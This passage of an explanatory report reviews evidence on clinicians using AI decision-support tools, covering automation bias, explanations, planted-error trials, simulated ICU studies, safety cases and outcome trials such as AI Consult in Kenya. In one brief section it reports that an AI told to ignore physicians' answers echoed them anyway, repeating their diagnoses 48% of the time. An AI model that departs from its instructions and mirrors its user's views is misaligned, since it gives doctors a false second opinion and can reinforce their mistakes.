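Everett and colleagues credit the gain over the 2024 trial to the collaborative design, because both trials used the same cases and scoring and the AI alone scored similarly in each. This is reasonable, but the physicians were different. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so practice with chatbots might explain part of the gain.

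The AI alone averaged 87%, based on 30 sampled responses. Neither group of physicians scored higher, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The study should have been a fair test of whether physicians and AI do better together, except that the written cases contained everything the AI needed, so a doctor's skill in questioning and examining the patient could not count for much.

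The same pattern appears beyond medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was more accurate, as in the example of 850 and 900 correct answers. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Most of these experiments used AI from before the current LLMs, and the average covers very different tasks, so it can't predict how well a particular sepsis alarm will work.

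A higher score for an AI is not enough reason for a hospital to remove the doctor. Average accuracy counts all errors equally, and a doctor may catch the few that would kill someone. A doctor can also notice that the software has mixed up two patients, an error that written test cases don't cover. But the evidence does undermine the assumption that adding a person to an accurate tool automatically makes it safer.

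### Do explanations help?

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but their record is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the image regions behind the prediction. The small gain from highlighting could easily be due to chance. *Does More Advice Help?* cites a meta-analysis that likewise found no significant difference between AI advice with and without explanations.

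Written explanations have done better in at least one trial. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and images. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

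| Format of advice | Accuracy of the AI | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) | Share who followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to find and correct the AI's errors. The last column offers little support for this, because radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They may have gained more from accepting good advice, which the AI also gave slightly more often in this format. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning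 no longer had a significant effect. The researchers argue that this discards the cases where the advice made the most difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favoured the reasoning. The experiment included only 20 patients, and no more than seven wrong diagnoses in any format, which is too few to settle the matter.

Radiologists given the list of five diagnoses followed a wrong first choice far more often than the others did. This is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. A list may look so thorough that people feel someone has already considered the alternatives.

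An explanation can raise accuracy without helping people spot errors, if it only persuades them to follow the AI more often. The doctor with RAIR and RSR both at 0.5 gets 850 cases right. If an explanation raises her RAIR to 0.6 and lowers her RSR to 0.4, she gets 720 + 108 + 32 = 860 right. She still can't tell good advice from bad, and she now avoids only 32 of the AI's mistakes instead of 40. If the model were biased and usually wrong when it disagreed with her, the same explanation would lower her accuracy.

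Experiments outside medicine have found signs that explanations can persuade people to follow an AI's advice without helping them reject it when it is wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar past examples were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one than people who saw which features mattered to the AI. But they were less likely than people with no explanation to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. Yet people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers who report only overall accuracy could mistake this persuasion for better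 judgement.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people fix on the first answer they see, one remedy is to have them commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis list this approach, a form of cognitive forcing, among the remedies that improved reliance, and they also list second opinions as helpful. However, 20 of their 22 experiments used novices, so most of the evidence comes from members of the public.

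In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who assessed a case before seeing the AI's assessment did no better than those who saw the AI's assessment first. Their overall scores were 3.0 points lower, which could be due to chance. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps were 8.9 points lower, which is probably a real difference. Deciding first might still help against automation bias. In this trial, the AI was more accurate than the physicians, so being swayed by it usually helped them, and the researchers planted no errors that physicians could have caught by deciding first.

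The doctors' answers also influenced the AI, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to ignore them when making its own assessment. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's assessment 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen the doctor's answers. A second opinion that repeats the first is of little use and may make a doctor more confident in a mistake. Designers could avoid this by having the software assess the case before it receives the doctor's view, and hiding the result until the doctor has answered.

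Physicians who answered before seeing the advice also took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, although the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. A physician making a difficult diagnosis can spare a minute and a half, but a pilot seconds from a collision can't.

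### Displayed uncertainty and training

Showing how sure the AI is should help people decide which advice to check, if the figure is reliable. Raees and Papangelis cite an experiment in which showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect on whether people relied on it appropriately. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a more recent trial with a better result, in which 72 physicians with training in AI each assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

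The trial can't show which of the two signals helped. The coloured light averaged ratings from three LLMs of different families, so it reflected more than ChatGPT's own uncertainty and in effect gave physicians a second opinion on each recommendation. This may work well against planted errors, which other models are unlikely to make. It would work less well when several models make the same error, and a green light could then make the physician less careful.

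The 20-hour training course in Pakistan covered what LLMs can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically, but physicians who took it still scored lower when the advice contained planted errors. The course may have made them less vulnerable to those errors, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Measuring the course's effect would require testing trained and untrained physicians on the same mixture of good and bad advice.

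Hospitals also cannot judge training by asking staff how they feel about the tool. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 96% of the physicians in each group said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. Raees and Papangelis warn that one cannot tell from trust and confidence whether people rely on a tool appropriately. A hospital would learn more by adding known errors to simulated cases and counting how many its staff catch and how much correct advice they reject.

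## Testing the person and the tool together

Joint testing measures the decisions people make with a tool, rather than the tool's output alone. Hospitals need it because the results depend on how the person handles disagreements with the tool, and separate tests of the person and the tool can't predict that. *Early development of decision support systems based on artificial intelligence* (Vasey, 2023) reviewed 37 studies of clinicians using such tools and found no robust evidence that the tools improved the clinicians' diagnoses. The review predates medical LLMs, but many of the tools it covers were accurate enough to be considered worth testing.

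### What a joint test needs

Researchers first need realistic cases, which include irrelevant details and leave the user to work out what matters. They also need a comparison without the tool, in which people use whatever help they would normally have. A weak comparison makes the tool look better than it is. Vasey built a prototype that recommended prescriptions for patients with complications after surgery, and compared its suggestions with a fixed list of the most common prescriptions. The prototype's first ten suggestions included no more of the drugs that doctors had actually prescribed than the first ten on the list, though it might have looked useful if compared with no help at all.

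The test also has to include bad advice, which researchers usually insert deliberately. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and each clinician works through ten, about 60% of the clinicians (0.95^10) will never see an error, and researchers will learn little about how clinicians respond to one.

Planting errors makes bad advice more common than it would be in practice, so researchers should report results separately for each quality of advice. A hospital can then weight the results by how often its own tool gives each kind. Suppose nurses make the right decision in 75% of cases unaided, 90% with good advice, 76% with mediocre advice and 45% with bad advice. If a tool's advice is good 85% of the time, mediocre 10% and bad 5%, they would be right in about 86% of cases (0.85 × 90 + 0.10 × 76 + 0.05 × 45). If its advice is good 50% of the time, mediocre 20% and bad 30%, they would be right in about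 74%, slightly worse than with no tool. This calculation assumes that nurses respond to bad advice the same way no matter how often they see it, which is doubtful.

### Nursing students and a misleading prediction

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University tested AI advice of varying quality on 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. The university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the experiment. Participants monitored patients remotely, using a display of vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest.

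Each participant assessed ten patients, sometimes without AI and sometimes with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, notes that marked the relevant data, or both. More accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the algorithm was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%.

A fall of more than 100% is possible only on a scale that goes below zero. The university's account doesn't define the scale, but it could be the gap between participants' concern for emergencies and their concern for stable patients. For example, if unaided participants rated their concern at 7 for emergencies and 3 for stable patients, the gap would be 4. A 50% improvement would widen it to 6, and a fall of more than 100% would make it negative, meaning that participants worried more about the stable patients than about the emergencies.

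The notes made little difference, even when they pointed to data that contradicted the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said overwhelmed any effect the notes had. The notes might have had more effect in a different design, so the result is stronger evidence against this display than against explanations in general.

Even with these figures, such a tool could do more good than harm on average. If good predictions improve performance by 55% and very bad ones lower it by 100%, a tool that was badly wrong one time in five would still raise average performance by 24% (0.8 × 55 − 0.2 × 100). But Morey argues that no algorithm is perfect, so in a safety-critical setting the people and the AI together must be able to cope when the algorithm performs poorly. A hospital that looks only at the average could approve a tool that causes nurses to miss emergencies they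 would have recognised without it.

The sample was large for this kind of work, since the same laboratory usually tests 20 to 30 people. But most participants were students, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show whether experience protects against a misleading prediction.

### Intensive-care physicians and unsafe doses

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested qualified doctors in a more realistic setting. At Imperial College London, 38 intensive-care physicians each saw six patients with sepsis in a simulated ward, with a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, they chose a dose of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor for the next hour, saw the AI's recommended doses, and chose again. They also said whether they would stop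 the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

The researchers made up the recommendations, which were for the same two treatments as the AI Clinician's. Four of the six were safe and two were unsafe, meaning the dose was far too high or too low. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase vasopressors for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

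| Physician's response | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |
| Did either or both | 92% | Between 36% and 65% |

(The separate figures for junior and senior physicians, 79% and 83%, imply that the overall rate for stopping unsafe advice was nearer 82%.)

The abstract compares the 92% for unsafe advice with the 29% for safe advice, but only the 92% includes requests for a second opinion. This makes physicians look better at telling safe from unsafe advice than they were. Including those requests for safe advice would raise the 29% to at least 36%, and to as much as 65% if no physician both stopped the advice and asked for help. Many of the requests also had little to do with the AI, because physicians had asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation.

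If a real tool gave 1,000 recommendations, 5% of them unsafe, and physicians responded as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 41 of the 50 unsafe recommendations and let about 9 through. They would also stop about 275 of the 950 safe ones. Only 13% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe, because unsafe recommendations are rare to begin with. A sepsis alarm has a low positive predictive value on a general ward for the same reason.

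Rejecting safe advice may do no harm, because "safe" here means only that the dose wasn't extreme, and the physician's own choice may have been just as good. But developers built the AI Clinician to find better doses than doctors usually choose, and a tool can't improve treatment if doctors reject its advice whenever it differs from what they would have done.

The count of 9 recommendations that get through also understates the influence of bad advice. After seeing an unsafe recommendation, physicians changed their own vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. As a share of the gap between their first dose and the AI's, the change was about the same for unsafe and safe advice. A physician could therefore refuse to let the AI give an extreme dose and still prescribe a worse dose than she first intended. Physicians who changed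 their dose the most tended to ask for a second opinion, which might correct the dose on a real ward.

Colleagues can make a physician's decisions worse as well as better. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, had intended to stop the recommendation but then agreed to let it through. Two people are too few to give a reliable rate, but testing each clinician alone at a computer would have missed the effect.

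Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of the physicians looked. The physicians looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) rather than 704. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations did not clearly increase on any of the four explanations beside it, though the sample was too small to rule out an increase. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more.

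### The public and medical chatbots

A doctor can recognise an absurd dose, but someone at home with a severe headache may not know which symptoms to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios and asked what care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions they had based that choice on. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

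The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three LLMs or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or the National Health Service website. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the LLMs:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
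|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and did worse than the control group. They chose the right level of care in less than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

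Information was lost at two points. On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only 69% when they relied on what participants told them. Participants then left about half of these correct suggestions out of their final answers. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those.

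The models' correct suggestions were also hard to pick out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, little better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random. In one extreme case, two participants gave the model very similar descriptions of the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

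The scores for the models alone don't represent an option that patients have, since somebody must first describe the symptoms. They do show that the models had enough medical knowledge to name the condition. But even with the full scenario, the models chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time, so better conversations could have solved only part of the problem.

Bean and colleagues also tried having another LLM play the patient, which would save developers the expense of recruiting people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and their results did not show which scenarios real people would find difficult. Exam questions were no better a guide, as some models scored over 80% on questions about a condition that fewer than 20% of their users identified.

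All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit. Participants were also paid £2.25 to play a role. With symptoms of their own, they might have tried harder or been too frightened to describe them well.

Other users have gained a lot from an LLM. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with an LLM chose the correct leading diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students probably know better than the public what to tell an LLM and which suggestions to take seriously, so the results of a joint test apply mainly to the kind of user who took part.

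### From a simulated ward to a real one

Several features of the Imperial experiment probably made physicians more vigilant than they would be at work. A third of the advice was unsafe, and the unsafe doses were so extreme that Festor and colleagues think they may have overestimated how often physicians would stop it. Physicians had no time pressure or other patients waiting, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively. Asking for a senior opinion had no drawback in the experiment, but few hospitals could provide one for 40% of hourly dosing decisions.

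Other features could have had the opposite effect. On a real ward, a physician can discuss the advice with several colleagues before acting on it, then watch how the patient's blood pressure responds and correct a bad dose. The simulation required a single decision for each patient. It may therefore overestimate how often physicians would initially reject bad advice and underestimate how often someone would correct it later. If physicians on a busy ward stopped only 60% of unsafe recommendations, 20 out of 50 would get through instead of 9, and the patients' safety would depend on those later corrections.

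Bad results in a simulation are more informative than good ones. If physicians with plenty of time and no distractions accept a dangerous dose recommended by the tool, a hospital has little reason to expect better at four in the morning. Physicians who reject the dose in the simulation may still accept it when they are tired.

Nagendran and colleagues defend simulation because it is nearly impossible to give every physician in a real hospital the same case, so an experiment there would need a prohibitively large sample. It would also be unethical for researchers to deliberately give dangerous advice about real patients. Aviation engineers similarly rely on simulated encounters to test collision warnings.

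### Small live studies under supervision

Before a large trial, a hospital can let a few clinicians use the tool on real patients under close supervision. For a tool that recommends sepsis treatment, the study might run in one intensive-care unit, with a senior physician approving every dose change that follows the tool's advice and a rule for ending the study if something goes wrong. The researchers would record each recommendation, what the physician did and why. They could also compare how often physicians rejected advice in the simulation and on the ward, to see how well the simulation had predicted their behaviour.

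Such a study can show that advice arrives too late, or that nurses and doctors read the same screen differently, but it can't establish that serious harm is rare. Even if none of 50 patients comes to harm, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The supervision will also have prevented some of the harm the tool would otherwise have caused.

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting these early live studies. Vasey led its development, and 151 experts from 18 countries rated the proposed items. The final checklist has 27 items. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* notes that DECIDE-AI emphasises human factors (how people work with the tool) and signs of possible harm. The guidelines for later trials put more weight on which version of the software was in use and whether the patient data had changed. Like TRIPOD+AI, DECIDE-AI covers only what researchers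 should report.

Hospitals can do some of this testing before they buy a tool. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* describes buyers who write their own clinical scenarios, watch staff use the product and run a test deployment on site. If a hospital finds a problem, it can still refuse to sign the contract.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It has three parts: a claim about safety, the reasoning that supports the claim, and evidence for each step of that reasoning. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long asked for safety cases.

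Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, produced evidence that could go into a safety case for the AI Clinician. They defined four dangerous treatment decisions, such as giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. They then retrained the software with a penalty for such decisions. A safety case for a sepsis adviser might deal with one of the four, leaving very low blood pressure untreated, like this:

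| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When physicians in this unit use the adviser, they leave septic patients with very low blood pressure untreated no more often than they do now. |
| Argument, step 1 | The adviser recommends leaving such patients untreated less often than physicians choose to. |
| Evidence for step 1 | On old records, the original AI Clinician made this choice less often than physicians did, and the developers then retrained it to avoid the choice. |
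| Argument, step 2 | When the adviser does recommend it, the physician usually refuses. |
| Evidence for step 2 | In the Imperial simulation, physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations. |

The evidence for step 1 is weaker than it looks. Across all four dangers, physicians made a dangerous choice at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points (2.2%), and the original AI Clinician did so at 20,079. The retrained version chose dangerously 12% less often than physicians, but still did so at 18,929 points (1.9%). The counts also come from the records used to train it, so the rate might be higher for new patients.

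Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 3 dangerous recommendations per 1,000 would get past the physician (19 × 0.17). That estimate may be too low, because it assumes physicians would spot this danger as often as they spotted the unsafe doses in the simulation, and the old records suggest they wouldn't. In those records, physicians gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid 53.7% of the time when patients' mean arterial pressure was below 55 mm Hg. A physician who would have left the patient untreated is unlikely to object when the software recommends the same.

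The developers could instead block the software from ever recommending this choice and have it alert a physician. Programmers can test such a rule directly, so the safety case would no longer depend on physicians spotting the error. But Festor and colleagues found that physicians tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, which may often have been sensible. If so, about half of the alerts could challenge physicians' deliberate decisions, and staff might start to ignore the alerts. A supervised live study could help settle this by recording why physicians leave these patients untreated.

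## Trials that measure deaths and other patient outcomes

A supervised live study can show whether staff use a tool safely. Researchers need an outcome trial, which compares what happens to people with and without the tool, to find out whether it saves lives. Such trials are scarce. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, searched five databases for comparative studies of AI tools that clinicians had used in adult general medicine. They found nine, one of which tested doctors on written cases. Four of the nine reported fewer deaths, but researchers had assigned the tool at random in only one of those four.

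### How researchers form the comparison group

In an individually randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each patient to have the tool's output shown to the clinician or withheld. With enough patients, the two groups will be similar, even in things nobody recorded, so a difference in deaths must come from the tool or from luck. One US emergency department did this with 598 septic patients. Taj and colleagues report that patients with an alert got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days compared with 22.5). The alert also notified a pharmacist, so the trial tested the software and the pharmacist together.

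When a trial randomises individual patients and the same doctor treats both groups, the doctor may apply what they learn from the tool's alerts to patients treated without them. This effect, called contamination, makes the tool look less useful than it is.

A cluster-randomised trial reduces contamination by randomising clinicians, wards or shifts rather than individual patients. However, patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the trial needs more patients. Chance can also leave the groups unbalanced when there are few clusters. Staff know their assignment before the patient arrives, which can affect who enters the trial. In a US trial of software that checks electrocardiograms (ECGs) for signs of a weak heart, patients entered only if a clinician ordered an ECG. Taj and colleagues point out that clinicians who knew they had the software may have ordered ECGs for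 different patients than those without it.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the tool and switches it on at a randomly chosen date. This suits managers who don't want to deny the tool to anyone. But patients treated with the tool are treated later on average, so any other improvement over the same months can look like a benefit of the tool. Researchers can adjust for time by comparing hospitals that have switched with those that haven't yet, but the adjustment usually assumes that all the hospitals would have followed the same trend without the tool.

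A before–after study compares patients treated before the hospital switched on the tool with those treated afterwards, without random assignment. Its estimate of the tool's effect therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed, such as staffing or the mix of patients. If the hospital bought the tool after a year with unusually many deaths, deaths would probably have fallen anyway.

Statistical adjustment can change whether an intervention appears to help patients. A review by ILCOR, an international body that assesses evidence on resuscitation, covers 56 non-randomised studies of rapid response teams, which rush to patients who deteriorate on a ward. In 25 of these studies, cardiac arrests fell significantly after the team started work, but the researchers had not adjusted for other differences. In one trial in the review, an apparent benefit disappeared after adjustment for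 clustering and time (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.48).

### The randomised trial of AI Consult

AI Consult is the LLM tool that Penda Health built into the electronic records of its clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Whenever a clinical officer fills in a field such as the diagnosis and moves on, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o and shows the reply as green, yellow or red. Green means no concerns, yellow is a bell the officer can open or ignore, and red is a pop-up the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

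*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reported a cluster-randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 clinics. The researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to use the same records without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. Treatment counted as having failed if the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Neither the callers nor the physicians who judged the reported events knew which patients' officers had used AI Consult.

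Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). Before adjustment, the odds of failure were slightly higher with AI (odds ratio 1.08). After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, the odds were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this difference could be due to chance.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

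The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. Randomisation divided the officers almost equally overall, but each clinic had only about six officers, so a clinic could easily end up with mostly AI users by chance. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of the 353 patients saw an officer with AI Consult, while at the Pipeline clinic 90 of 675 did.

This matters if treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others. Here is an invented example with two clinics, one of which has sicker patients:

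| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

Patients do better with AI at both clinics, but the combined figures make AI look harmful because three-quarters of the AI patients attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. Adjusting for clinic removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic.

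Something similar probably happened in Kenya, where differences between individual officers may also have contributed. The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, though still uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented about 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. They also report that the estimate favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

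Problems in the trial could have affected the result in either direction. The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group but only 29 in the other, a noticeable gap given that only 196 treatments failed in total. A configuration error also gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult for a time, which would tend to hide any benefit.

The trial also had little chance of detecting a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They would have needed about four times as many patients to detect a reduction as small as the one they estimated.

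### Better notes and unheeded alerts

Six family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and rated the notes higher when the officer had AI Consult. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. Agweyu and colleagues take this as strong evidence of better care as well as better documentation. But officers could copy parts of the LLM's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

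The physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases.

Officers ignored only 232 alerts, so they must have followed at least some of the advice in at least 484 of those 716 unjustified responses. In most of these cases, they had presumably acted on some of the good advice and left out the rest, which is partial under-reliance. Some officers may have had unrecorded reasons, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. Even so, the figures suggest that the tool's advice was often better than the care patients received, and that the trial may have measured only part of the tool's potential benefit.

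Agweyu and colleagues conclude in their summary that AI assistance was "safe". They found no serious adverse events caused by the tool, but only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with AI nearly doubling the odds of death or hospital admission. The researchers warn that the trial provides little evidence about rare harms.

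### Fewer errors without healthier patients

An earlier study of AI Consult had more favourable results. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where about half of the clinicians had the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

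Staff from Penda and OpenAI wrote that study together. OpenAI had no role in designing or analysing the later trial, though it gave Penda computing credits and technical advice. Despite their differing headlines, both studies found that reviewers preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool, and neither found a clear difference in how patients fared.

One reason may be that most errors in primary care do no lasting damage. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients have conditions that get better by themselves. Korom and colleagues' results imply about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 50 of those errors makes treatment fail, the tool would prevent between one and two failures per 1,000 patients, but the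 trial was designed to detect a reduction of 10.

A benefit that small could still justify the tool, which cost about $0.04 per patient to run. Spending on antibiotics was also $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group. These figures leave out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

### How many patients it takes to count deaths

Six patients died during the Kenyan trial, or about 6 in 10,000. Suppose that researchers wanted to know whether AI Consult could halve that rate, to 3 in 10,000. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

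n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With p₁ = 0.0006 and p₂ = 0.0003:

n = 7.84 × 0.0009 ÷ 0.00000009 ≈ 78,000

The trial would therefore need about 78,000 patients per group, or 157,000 in total. The number grows quickly for smaller effects and shrinks for more common outcomes:

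| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Patients per group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Death, halved | 0.06% | 0.03% | 78,000 |
| Death, reduced by a fifth | 0.06% | 0.048% | 588,000 |
| Treatment failure, halved | 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| Treatment failure, reduced as estimated in Kenya | 2% | 1.55% | 13,300 |

All of these figures assume that researchers randomise individual patients. In a cluster trial, they have to multiply them by the design effect:

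design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how much more alike patients in the same cluster are than patients in different clusters. Agweyu and colleagues treated each clinical officer's patients as a cluster and assumed about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies an ICC of about 0.006. With the same design effect, the trial measuring deaths would need 235,000 patients and about 2,600 clinical officers.

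A trial like the Kenyan one mainly needs more clinicians, and running it for longer would not have been enough. With an ICC of 0.006, even an unlimited number of patients seen by the same 103 officers would provide only as much information as about 18,000 individually randomised patients. The ICC for deaths may be lower than that for treatment failure, which would raise that limit. Independent academics advised the Kenyan team that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

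### The Epic Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals

Deaths are much easier to study among patients who are already very ill. Epic's Deterioration Index estimates how likely a hospital patient is to become dangerously ill from any cause. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) measured its AUROC at 0.81 in seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. In July 2026, Nahass and colleagues published a before–after study of the index in *NEJM AI*, covering 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals run by RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey health system.

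Staff there had tested the index from February 2023 and then set up three alert tiers. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a score of 60 or more out of 100 triggers a red alert, and the hospitals decided to notify the rapid response team rather than the patient's own doctor or nurse. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality among inpatients* (Cheng, 2026) notes that the teams also responded to more patients after the change.

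The share of high-risk patients who died fell from 23.1% before the alerts began to 18.6% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds ratio for death was 0.82. Among patients who scored just below the alert threshold, the odds ratio was 0.99, so their risk of death had hardly changed.

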